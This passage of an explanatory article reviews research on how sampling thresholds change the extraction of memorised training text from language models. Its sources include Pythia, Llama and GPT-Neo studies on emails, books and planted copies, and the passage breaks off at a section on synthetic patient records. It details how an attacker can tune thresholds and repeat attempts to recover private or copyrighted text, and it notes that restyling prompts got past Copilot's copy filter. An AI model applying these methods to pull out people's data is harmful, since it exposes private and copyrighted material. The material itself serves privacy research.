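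Under full sampling, $Z_t$, the total probability of the tokens kept at step $t$, is always 1. Nucleus sampling keeps $Z_t$ at or above $p$, so each step multiplies the chance of reproducing the sequence by at most $1/p$. With $p = 0.9$, a 50-token sequence becomes at most $(1/0.9)^{50}$, or about 194, times as likely as under full sampling. Top-k sampling has no comparable limit.

A researcher can compute E without sampling by running the whole passage through the model once, reading off the probability of each true token, applying the cut-off and multiplying the results. The same run gives E for every threshold. Hayes and colleagues checked the method by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the passages appeared about as often as the calculation predicted.

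The table shows two invented passages of 50 tokens. In one, the model gives every true token a probability of 95%, the 39 next most likely tokens share 4%, and the rest of the vocabulary shares 1%. The other passage is the same except at one step, where the true token has 8% and another token has 92%.

| Rule | All 50 tokens at 95% | One token at 8%, behind a rival at 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 7.7% | 0.65% |
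| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.94 | 100% | 8% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.99 | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 12.7% | 1.1% |

With p = 0.9, a token with 95% probability fills the nucleus alone, so the model always reproduces the passage without a rival. In the other passage, the rival has 92% probability and also fills the nucleus alone, so the model can never reproduce that passage. Raising p to 0.94 adds the true token to the nucleus at that step, while the other 49 steps remain certain, and E rises from zero to 8%. As p rises further, other tokens enter the nucleus at those 49 steps and E falls towards its value under full sampling.

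Every passage follows this pattern under nucleus sampling. For each true token, the tokens that the model ranks above it have some total probability, and E is zero until p exceeds the largest of these totals, which is 0.92 for the passage with the rival. E is highest just past that point and never rises as p grows further. Top-k sampling gives the same pattern, with E zero until k reaches the worst rank of any true token. Loosening a threshold therefore makes some passages possible for the first time and others less likely.

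### Passages that a cut-off cannot block

Nucleus sampling discards a token only if the tokens ranked above it have a total probability of at least p, so a discarded token has probability at most 1 − p. A passage is never more probable than its least probable token. If a passage has an E above 1 − p under full sampling, nucleus sampling therefore keeps every token in it, and E cannot fall. With p = 0.9, this applies to every passage that full sampling would reproduce more than one time in ten.

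A token discarded by top-k sampling ranks below k others, so its probability is at most 1/(k + 1), and so is that of any passage containing it. With k = 40, the model can therefore still generate every passage that had more than a 2.4% chance of appearing in a single attempt without the cut-off. With greedy decoding (k = 1), the threshold is 50%, and the model reproduces every passage above it with certainty. A cut-off can block only passages that were fairly unlikely to appear in any single attempt, and it makes the most likely passages appear more often.

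### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If one attempt succeeds with probability E, it fails with probability 1 − E, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − E)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1 - E)^n$$

Solving for n shows that reaching a chosen level of certainty c takes log(1 − c)/log(1 − E) attempts, rounded up. An even chance of reproducing the passage with the rival takes 107 attempts under full sampling and 9 under nucleus sampling with p = 0.94, but no number of attempts is enough with p = 0.9.

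Repeated attempts change which decoding rule exposes more. If an attacker wants both passages in the table, greedy decoding always produces one and never the other. Top-k with k = 40 produces 0.14 passages on average from a single attempt at each. After fifteen or more attempts at each, it has produced more than one on average, because the passage without a rival has almost certainly appeared and the other may have too.

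Sampling many times helps someone extract a training sequence only if they can recognise the right output. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can often check phone and credit card numbers by other means. Someone trying to copy an unfamiliar book has no such check.

### Ten thousand emails

Hayes and colleagues calculated E for 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The emails are in the Pile, a public text collection used to train the Pythia models. Each test used 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target, with top-k sampling at k = 40 and T = 1. The ceiling in the table is the share of emails that the model could reproduce given unlimited attempts.

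| Model | Greedy decoding | Ceiling under top-k, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.76% | 5.27% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

Greedy decoding misses a memorised passage if the model ranks even one of its tokens second. In one of the paper's Wikipedia examples, Pythia 12B continued an article about a Japanese handball player by placing him at the 1984 Olympics. The true text is identical except that it says 1988. Top-k sampling would reproduce the exact text in about one in eleven attempts.

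The cut-off sets the ceiling, which counts every email whose E is above zero, however small. For Pythia 2.8B, roughly 9,000 of the emails contain a true token outside the top 40, so top-k sampling with k = 40 can never produce them. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 blocked slightly fewer. Under full sampling every token has some probability, so the ceiling would be 100% and would not measure memorisation.

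Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) warn in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that a maximum of this kind is a very loose upper bound, since it also includes text that a model could produce without having memorised it. They reran the email experiment on the two smaller models and got the same rates. They also found that the original code left out the start-of-text marker. Restoring it raised the maximum for Pythia 1B from 5.27% to 5.52%.

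Sampling extracts less than greedy decoding when attempts are few. Hayes and colleagues counted an email as extractable if the chance of at least one success reached a chosen level. With Pythia 2.8B, sampling needed more than 169 attempts per email to match the greedy rate when the required chance was 99.9%, and more than 17 when it was 50%. By the formula above, both results correspond to an E of about 4%, so about 1.3% of the emails had an E at least that high. With fewer than ten attempts and a high required chance, the extraction rate was close to zero. A greedy test can therefore overstate what an ordinary user would see and understate what a persistent attacker could extract.

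Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B reproduced more of the emails under greedy decoding than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same collection, but GPT-Neo reproduced more under top-k sampling at every number of attempts.

With hundreds of thousands of attempts, a model might produce an email by luck. To test this, Hayes and colleagues repeated the measurement on 10,000 emails from a 2007 collection for testing spam filters, which they treated as unseen. At 90% certainty and 500,000 attempts, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 0.3% of those emails and 4.4% of the Enron ones. At 10% certainty, the rate for the unseen emails stayed at effectively zero until about 50,000 attempts. This is good evidence that most of the Enron matches came from memorisation, although business emails and emails in a spam-filter collection may differ in how predictable they are.

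### Changing the threshold

In an appendix, Hayes and colleagues varied k, p and the temperature for Pythia 2.8B on the same emails. With one attempt and a required certainty of 10%, k = 2 extracted about 1.5% of the emails, slightly more than greedy decoding, while k = 40 and k = 80 extracted fewer. With more attempts, larger values of k overtook smaller ones. Larger values of p and the temperature also extracted more emails once there were enough attempts.

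No setting was therefore the most or least risky at every number of attempts. As the two invented passages illustrate, a strict threshold gives a few passages a high E and blocks the rest, which suits an attacker with one attempt. An attacker with thousands of attempts does better under a loose threshold, because many more passages have a small chance of being generated.

Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found the same reversal in Meta's Llama and OPT model families. They used 50-token prompts and asked for either the next 50 tokens or a four-token name of a person, place or organisation. Across five datasets, the random decoding rules overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 attempts per passage, and within about 20 for all but one combination of rule and dataset. Measuring only a single attempt understated the leakage by up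 to 2.14 times for an attacker with 30 attempts.

A passage counted as leaked after n attempts if its E was above 1/n. At that threshold, the chance of at least one success is only about 63%, so the counts describe typical outcomes, not guaranteed ones. Larger models and longer prompts extracted more on average, but 30% to 42% of the passages were easier to extract with a smaller model or a shorter prompt.

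### Individual books

A model can have a low average rate and still have memorised an entire work. Cooper et al. (2025) measured 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers have used for training. For each window of 100 tokens, they used the first half as the prompt and calculated E for the second half under top-k sampling with k = 40. They moved the window forward 10 characters at a time through each book.

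A passage counted as extracted if its E was at least 0.1%, which is a demanding standard for 50 tokens. If the model gives every true token a probability of 90%, E is about 0.5%, and at 87% it falls to about 0.1%. Llama 3.1 70B met this standard for about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, the highest rate of any model in that test.

The next table shows how much of two books lies in passages above stricter levels of E. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its use of books.

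| Model | Book | E at least 1% | E at least 10% | E at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*. The calculation used top-k sampling with k = 40, but it also has implications for nucleus sampling. A token that nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would discard has at most a 10% chance under top-k sampling too, so a passage with an E above 10% cannot contain such a token. Switching to nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would therefore block almost none of the three-quarters of *Harry Potter* in the 10% column.

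These figures are for 50-token pieces, each prompted with text from the book itself, so an attacker would already need half of the text. But for *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues started Llama 3.1 70B with the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let beam search continue in steps of 50 tokens, using the model's own output as context. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, the program inserted the next chapter heading. The output was a nearly word-for-word copy of the whole book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical. Beam search is deterministic, so repeating the procedure on the same hardware gives the same text.

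To check that the 0.1% standard excluded lucky matches, they ran the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations came near the standard. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most probable of about 62,000 passages had an E below one in a quadrillion.

### Near copies

The calculations so far count only exact matches. A cut-off can make the exact text impossible while guaranteeing a near copy. In the example with the rival, suppose the rival differs from the true token only in the spacing around a dash, and the model then continues as before. With p = 0.9, the exact passage has an E of zero, but every attempt yields a copy that differs only in that spacing.

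Tiwari and Suh found real cases of this kind among the names they studied. Under top-k sampling, the model could never produce "Mariano Rahoy", a misspelling in its training data, but it produced "Mariano Rajoy", the correct name of the former Spanish prime minister, 97% of the time. They then asked how often a version with exactly one wrong token was more likely than the exact name. The figures for full sampling are lower bounds, because the exact calculation would have required too much computation.

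| Rule | Names from Common Crawl | Names from the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10.95% | 9.26% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.6 | 10.14% | 12.71% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 26.42% | 40.0% |
| Full sampling | at least 36.2% | at least 51.87% |

For most names, an exact copy was more likely than a copy with one error, at least under a cut-off. After a wrong token, the model has to produce the remaining tokens correctly from a context it did not see in training. Most of the likeliest errors were in the last token, after which nothing has to follow. A cut-off further reduces the total probability of one-error copies because it sets the probability of most of them to zero, while full sampling allows a very large number of them, each with a tiny probability.

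Near copies may still add considerable risk. Tiwari and Suh compared the exact name with versions that contain an error, but anyone worried about privacy or copyright needs the combined probability of both. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, estimated that total for 50-token passages by counting every continuation within an edit distance of five tokens from the true text.

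Adding up the probabilities of all these continuations is not feasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from the true one by at most two replacements. Generating outputs and counting the near copies can take about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead ran beam search under the top-k rule. At each step, the search kept the 20 most probable partial texts and extended each with its 40 allowed tokens. It then added up the probabilities of the finished texts that were within five edits of the true continuation. The total is a lower bound because the search may drop some near copies. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

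The search works because a passage that is likely enough to matter rarely departs from the model's top-ranked token. A token ranked second or lower has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens bring E below 0.1%. A 50-token continuation with an E of at least 0.1% can therefore contain at most nine of them.

The results below are for OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The sampling figures count passages whose total probability is at least 0.1%.

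| Method | Exact matches | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia passages from after the training data ended. Counting near copies made a larger difference for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, bringing 1,606 more passages above the 0.1% standard. Of these, 1,289 had an exact E of zero because the true text contained a token outside the top 40. The 1,606 passages had an average 8.6% chance of appearing as a near copy, and the highest chance was 86.3%. In one passage, the difference was a space after the dash in "money—that", and the model produced a near copy at least 77.7% of the time.

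If a cut-off reduces exact extraction to zero, that is only weak evidence of protection, because the cut-off may have just corrected a misprint in the passage and left the model able to reproduce the rest.

### What counts as proof

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues show that reproduction alone does not prove memorisation. They asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others, including each passage in the prompt. The model repeated both kinds equally often, so its success with the training passages was no evidence of memorisation.

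One proposal is to base a claim of memorisation on a comparison with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. A researcher calculates E for each unseen passage, using the same prompts and decoding rule as for the passage under test, and ranks the results. With 999 unseen passages and a tolerated false-positive rate of 1%, the passage under test has to beat the tenth-highest score. If it were also unseen, it would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it would pass by luck at most 1% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the unseen passages resemble the one under test in source, format and length, and if none of them is in the training data.

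Short phrases are easier to guess, so the E required to count a continuation as memorised depends heavily on its length. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, again with k = 40, a strict setting required an E of 95% for a 10-token continuation but only about 0.0009% for a 50-token one. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and after subtracting that rate, the test identified 1.06% of the training passages as memorised from 10 tokens and 2.64% from 50.

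A single book has no population of similar books to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues compared each book with a later one by the same author. They removed quotations that the model could have learned elsewhere, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the later book compared with *The Hunger Games*. They then used the highest E in the later book as the standard for the earlier one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the standards lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By these standards, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

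Nobody will ever extract a passage with an E of 10⁻²¹, because a 95% chance of seeing it once would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages whose E exceeds the standard set by unseen text and that a realistic number of attempts is nearly certain to produce. With a limit of 100,000 attempts and 95% certainty, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualified when counting exact copies and 18.7% when counting near copies.

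The cut-off affects both tests, even though memorisation is a property of the model's weights. Every E uses k = 40, so a passage with one true token ranked 41st scores zero and cannot count as memorised, however probable its other 49 tokens are. The 68.5% is therefore a minimum, and a smaller k would have excluded more passages.

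## What happens to memorised text when the threshold is varied

A looser threshold can increase or reduce copying, depending on how strongly the model has memorised the passages, and that depends heavily on how often each one appeared in training. Because ordinary web data contains an unknown number of copies of any passage, some researchers plant a known number, train a model on the resulting data and measure how much of the text it reproduces.

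### An experiment with planted copies

Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, tested whether the randomness of nucleus sampling would make a model depart from a memorised sequence. They took about 500,000 files from OpenWebText, a public, deduplicated collection of web pages. They included 280 of the files twice, another 280 three times, and so on up to 30 times, so 8,120 files were repeated. Each group of 280 had the same mix of short and long files.

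They then trained two GPT-Neo models further on this data, one with 125 million parameters and the other with 350 million. To test a file, they gave the model its first 150 tokens and let it generate text until it produced an end token or reached 512 tokens. A file counted as reproduced only if the output matched the rest of the file exactly.

The table shows the share of files that each model reproduced. Greedy decoding and p = 0.2 gave results within a percentage point of each other.

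| Model | p | 10 copies | 15 copies | 20 copies | 25 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.2 | 0% | 10% | 69% | 97% | 99% |
| 125M | 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 67% | 97% | 99% |
| 125M | 0.6 | 0% | 7% | 58% | 94% | 99% |
| 125M | 0.8 | 0% | 4% | 37% | 78% | 93% |
| 350M | 0.2 | 9% | 35% | 75% | 93% | 98% |
| 350M | 0.4 | 8% | 34% | 74% | 92% | 98% |
| 350M | 0.6 | 7% | 32% | 70% | 90% | 98% |
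| 350M | 0.8 | 5% | 26% | 59% | 84% | 95% |

With five copies, neither model reproduced any file at any setting. Copying then rose steeply as the number of copies increased, and the looser thresholds reduced it most during this rise. By 30 copies, both models reproduced more than 90% of the files at every threshold.

Borec and colleagues concluded that the larger model copied more at every threshold, but in their figures for 25 copies, the smaller model copied more at every p up to 0.6. The models also differed in batch size, as the researchers updated the smaller one after every 16 files and the larger one after every 4. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that larger batches lead to more word-for-word copying, mainly of sequences seen more than 32 times. That result comes from batches of half a million tokens or more, so it may not apply here.

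### Why a higher p stops helping

Borec and colleagues attribute the limited effect mostly to the one-token nucleus described earlier, which turns nucleus sampling into greedy decoding. They plotted the probability of the top token for four files that appeared 1, 5, 15 and 25 times. The more copies the model had seen, the more often the top token's probability exceeded 0.2, and sometimes it exceeded 0.4.

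One-token nuclei are common in ordinary text too. *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) found that when models wrote stories, the nucleus often shrank to a single token, even at higher values of p. But a story usually also has steps where the nucleus contains several tokens, and a model that departs from a training text at one of these steps is unlikely to return to it. A heavily memorised passage may have no such steps.

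An invented example shows why the number of copies in training matters so much. Suppose a model ranks every true token in a passage first and gives each more than 80%, except for ten tokens that get 70% each, with one rival at 20%. With p = 0.6, the nucleus holds one token at every step, so the model always reproduces the passage. With p = 0.8, the rival enters the nucleus at the ten uncertain steps. The true token's share there is 0.7/0.9, or 78%, so the chance of drawing it all ten times is 8%. If more copies in training reduce the uncertain steps to three, the chance of reproducing the passage is 47%, and if they remove all ten, it is 100%. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore makes the model much less likely to reproduce a partly memorised passage but has no effect on a fully memorised one.

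### Whether "ineffectiveness" is the right word

The study's title fits the results for 25 and 30 copies much better than those for intermediate counts. In a finer breakdown of the range from 15 to 20 copies, raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the 125M model's rate of exact reproduction by roughly half at every count. At 19 copies, for example, it fell from 55% to 25%. The 350M model's rate fell by between a sixth and just over a quarter. Borec and colleagues acknowledge that a larger nucleus works well in this range, although they call the overall effect modest in their summary.

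Borec and colleagues also stopped at p = 0.8, and they name the lack of results at 0.9 and 0.95 as a limitation. People commonly use those values for open-ended text. Reproduction fell faster as p rose. For the 125M model at 20 copies, it fell by 2 percentage points between p = 0.2 and 0.4, by 9 between 0.4 and 0.6, and by 21 between 0.6 and 0.8. If greedy decoding reproduces a file, every true token in it ranks first, so a larger nucleus can only lower the chance of reproducing it. Copying at 0.95 would therefore probably have been well below 37%.

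Borec and colleagues also compared nucleus sampling with greedy decoding but not with full sampling, which has no cut-off. Any added randomness tends to reduce copying relative to greedy decoding. Deciding whether to use a cut-off requires a comparison with full sampling, and the studies of unprompted text below suggest that the cut-off increases copying.

The models were very small by current standards, and the researchers trained only their attention heads (the parts that relate each token to earlier ones), because earlier work had found that this produced the most memorisation. The number of copies a text needs before the models reproduce it much more often is therefore specific to this experiment. Thirty copies among about 680,000 files are also a much larger share of the data than thirty copies in a web-scale collection.

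Later experiments have planted copies of passages in the pretraining data of larger models. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models trained on data into which passages from Project Gutenberg books were inserted. The models were trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves out selected tokens when calculating the training error, so that the model never learns a passage as an unbroken sequence. In the test, the 70-billion-parameter model was given 500 tokens of each passage, and its next 500 were compared with the original. Goldfish loss protected against copying under both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 at T = 1. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares ordinary training with training in which the model fills a gap in the middle of a text, using 12 groups of 2,810 book excerpts that the models saw between 1 and 128 times. Neither experiment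 was designed to measure how copying changes across a range of thresholds.

### Near copies

Borec and colleagues also scored the outputs that were not exact copies by comparing each with the true text. They used BLEU-4, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | p | 1 copy | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
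| 125M | 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 350M | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 350M | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

BLEU scores were close to zero for files that the models had seen once. At ten copies, the 125M model reproduced no file exactly, but its outputs shared a good deal of wording with the originals. Borec and colleagues call this "soft" memorisation, in which the model alternates between remembered and new text. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) describes a definition that counts an output as an approximate copy when its BLEU score is above 0.75. Only the 30-copy scores come near that level, and they average few files because exact copies are excluded. If the 125M model reproduced 99% of 280 files exactly at p = 0.2, about three were left to average.

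The two measurements together give a rough idea of what happens when a looser threshold breaks a copy. At 20 copies, the 125M model failed to reproduce 31% of the files exactly at p = 0.2 and 63% at p = 0.8. A copy with one wrong word in a hundred still has a BLEU-4 score of about 0.97, so if the extra 32% of files had become near copies like this, the average score would have risen from 0.40 to about 0.7. Instead it fell to 0.34, so it seems that the model usually went on to write something different once the sampler drew a wrong token. The two sets of figures are not exactly comparable because the BLEU test used longer prompts, of 250 tokens.

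Larger models may recover more easily. In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 1 13B, under top-k sampling with k = 40, produced the exact continuation 14.3% of the time. Counting two slightly different versions as well raised the total to at least 35.8%, and one of those versions was more likely than the true text.

### Copying without a training prompt

These experiments prompted models with the real opening of a training text, which most users never supply. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) instead let models generate text without a prompt. They counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data and in the output, scaling the output counts as if the model had generated as much text as the training data contained.

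A model that had memorised its data perfectly would produce a sequence with ten copies in the training data ten times as often as a sequence with one. The real models produced it about 1,000 times as often. If that relationship held at every number of copies, doubling the copies would make a sequence eight times as common in the output.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared sampling rules on a model with 117 million parameters. A smaller k or a lower temperature led to more word-for-word copies of training text. Every rule produced very few copies of text that appeared only a few times in the training data, so the threshold mostly changed how often the model repeated text that appeared many times.

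Lee, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, looked for looser forms of copying as well as word-for-word copies. They used texts that OpenAI had released from four sizes of GPT-2, 10,000 for each combination of size and decoding rule. They found the ten training documents most similar to each text and ran a plagiarism detector on each pair. A word-for-word copy had to share at least 256 characters with the training document. The table gives their counts for one pretrained model.

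| Rule | Word for word | Paraphrase | Reused idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 47 | 16 | 5 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 65 | 32 | 38 |
| Nucleus | 70 | 32 | 15 |

The difference in word-for-word copies is small enough that chance could explain much of it. The gap is much clearer when the three columns are added together, giving 68 cases for full sampling, 135 for top-k and 117 for nucleus sampling. The cut-offs led to more copying at all four model sizes. The last column is the least reliable because the detector missed most cases of reused ideas in two test sets. Lee, Le and colleagues suggest that removing the less likely tokens pushes the model towards memorised ones. The rescaling described earlier has this effect.

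### An attacker who chooses the threshold

Someone trying to recover training text can tune the threshold for that purpose. In *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023) used 100-token passages that appear only once in the Pile. They gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first half of each passage, generated candidates for the second half, and kept those to which the model assigned the highest probability.

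The share of passages they recovered peaked at p ≈ 0.6, 31% above their baseline, and fell at lower and higher p. Increasing k reduced the share, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised it from 37.0% to 48.9%. The peak in p fits the calculations in the previous section, where a strict threshold blocks passages whose true tokens do not all rank first. The planted files of Borec and colleagues show no such peak, probably because the copies had already moved most true tokens to the top of the ranking.

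The exact setting mattered little within a broad range. A hand-picked combination of k = 5, p = 0.6 and T = 0.4 recovered 48.8% of the passages, and an automatic search that chose k = 24, p = 0.8 and T = 0.58 recovered 49.4%. Beam search that kept only two partial texts at each step recovered 50.6%, so an attacker who can run the model directly can avoid choosing thresholds. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found a smaller gain from beam search on other passages from the Pile, where keeping 100 partial texts extracted just under 2 percentage points more than greedy decoding on average.

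These passages were evidently easier to extract than the Enron emails, since their recovery rates are far higher, but they still show that a model can memorise text it has seen once. Kandpal and colleagues found that such text rarely appears in unprompted output, but prompting the model with part of the passage makes it much easier to retrieve.

### Removing duplicates before training

In the planted-copy experiment, for files with 15 to 20 copies, raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced exact reproduction about as much as removing one to three copies. For the 125M model at 16 copies, raising p cut the rate from 22% to 10%, and so did removing one copy with p left at 0.2. Going from 20 copies to 10 at p = 0.2 cut the 125M model's rate from 69% to zero and the 350M model's from 75% to 9%.

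In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) also found large effects in tests on web data. They used C4, a large collection of web pages in which one 61-word sentence about wedding ideas appears more than 60,000 times. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4, a version without near-duplicate documents, and a version without repeated strings of at least 50 tokens. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt, all with top-k sampling at k = 50. The researchers counted every generated token that belonged to a 50-token sequence from the training data.

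| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Removing duplicates did not make the models worse at predicting new text, and in some cases it improved perplexity by up to 10%. Kandpal and colleagues tested a million samples from each of two of these models. The model trained on the original data produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, and the model trained without repeated strings produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

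A cut-off would need an effect of this size to matter as much. In the comparison of GPT-2 texts, switching between full sampling and a cut-off changed the total number of copies by a factor of about two. In another result from the same researchers, though, the sampling rule made more difference than cleaning the training data. Lee, Le and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on scientific papers about COVID-19, once with a random sample of the papers and once after removing near-duplicates, about 6% of the total. They then checked 5,000 outputs for each sampling rule. With top-k sampling, the cleaning reduced the total cases of all three kinds of copying from 550 to 398. Full sampling from the uncleaned model gave only 101. Nearly all of the difference was in paraphrases and reused ideas, as word-for-word copies were rare under every rule. Full sampling from such a small model also produces more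 incoherent text, which is less likely to resemble a real paper.

Removing duplicates has limits of its own:

- **Near duplicates.** Many copied web pages differ only in a place name or a date, and a search for identical strings can miss them. C4 contained one group of 250,933 near-identical pages.
- **Text that remains familiar.** *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that OLMo-2-1B-Exp could reproduce a significant number of 1,000 sequences that researchers had removed from its training data. Similar passages elsewhere in the data may explain some of these cases, and others may simply have been predictable.
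- **Prompts from duplicated text.** The models that Lee, Ippolito and colleagues trained on cleaned data still reproduced the true continuation more often when the prompt came from a text with duplicates.
- **Private data.** A password or a medical record may appear only once, so removing duplicates does not protect it.
- **Useful repetition.** Credits to an author often recur across documents, and removing them could leave a model with the content but not its source.

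Cleaning the data also has almost no effect on one form of membership inference, though it makes the other two attacks tested much weaker. Kandpal and colleagues gave each attack equal numbers of copied and new sequences from a model's output and measured how often it ranked a copied sequence above a new one, where 0.5 is chance. The attack that compares the model with a reference model scored 0.88 with the original data and 0.87 with the cleaned data.

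Only the developer can clean the training data, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its threshold. Blocking copies during generation is a more direct defence than changing the threshold. Satvaty and colleagues describe MemFree decoding, which checks the most recent tokens against the training data after each token is sampled and resamples if it finds a match. The check needs access to the training data or an index of it. MemFree greatly reduced the similarity between outputs and training text in GPT-Neo models, but changing the style of the prompt was enough to get past a similar filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

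## Synthetic patient records

Removing duplicates does little to protect hospital records, but researchers still train autoregressive models on them to generate artificial patients whose data hospitals could share more freely. The sampling threshold affects how believable those patients are, how well they match the real population and whether any copy a real person.

### From a hospital database to a sequence of tokens

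Privacy rules, consent requirements and limits on data sharing make real patient records slow to obtain. In *CEHR-GPT*, Pang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a generator of synthetic records using data from Columbia University's medical centre in New York. They required that medical outcomes be about as common in the synthetic records as in the real ones, and that prediction models trained on the synthetic records perform about as well as models trained on real ones.

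Their program turns each patient's history into one line of tokens. The first four give the year of the first visit and the patient's age, gender and race. The visits follow in order, each with a start marker, a token for the type of visit, codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, and an end marker. Between visits, a token gives the gap in days, with a single token for all gaps over 1,080 days. Hospital stays also have tokens for the days that pass and for where the patient went afterwards. A record might begin "2015, age 52, female, white, visit starts, outpatient, type 2 diabetes, metformin, visit ends, 90 days, visit starts".

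The model learns to predict the next token, as a language model does. A second program turns its output back into database tables and discards any sequence that breaks the format. About 98% of sequences passed this check.

One bad draw can do more damage in a synthetic patient record than in prose. If the sampler draws a gap of 900 days where 14 would be normal, every later event in the record is delayed by more than two years, and the patient drops out of any study of one-month readmission.

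### Six settings, a million patients each

Pang and colleagues began with 3.7 million patients and trained their model on the roughly 2.3 million whose records had at least 20 tokens. To generate a patient, they copied the first four tokens from a real record and let the model sample the rest, so the threshold did not affect the mix of ages and sexes. They generated a million sequences at each of six settings: top-k with k = 100, 200 and 300, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.90, 0.95 and 1 (full sampling). Their table of prediction results omits p = 0.90. They compared the synthetic and real data at three levels of difficulty.

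Looser thresholds better reproduced how many patients have each code. Full sampling and p = 0.95 had the lowest KL divergence from the real frequencies, k = 300 and k = 200 were slightly worse and about equal, and k = 100 was the worst. This is consistent with how much probability each threshold removes. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 removes at most 5%, while top-k can remove far more when hundreds of the roughly 17,000 medical codes are plausible.

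Pang and colleagues next counted pairs, meaning how often one code comes before another in the same patient's record. Full sampling was among the best settings for single codes, but for pairs it had the highest divergence of the five thresholds they discuss. The closest match was k = 300, followed by p = 0.95, with k = 100 and k = 200 slightly behind. They suggest that admitting more tokens widens the range of possible patient histories, which makes the real patterns harder to match.

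Simple counting probably explains part of the reversal. A code placed in the wrong patient's record can leave the total number of patients with that code about right, but every pair it forms is wrong. In a record with 50 different codes, one misplaced code is 2% of the codes but appears in 49 of the 1,225 pairs, or 4%.

At p = 0.95, common codes appeared in the synthetic records at nearly the same frequency as in the real data, but the frequencies of rare codes were more scattered. The real data contained a few errors in which women had conditions that only men can have, and the model made some of these errors more common. The conditions that most often occurred with type 2 diabetes were mostly the same in both datasets, but the datasets agreed less on a measure that gives more weight to how specific an association is.

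### Predicting what happens to the patients

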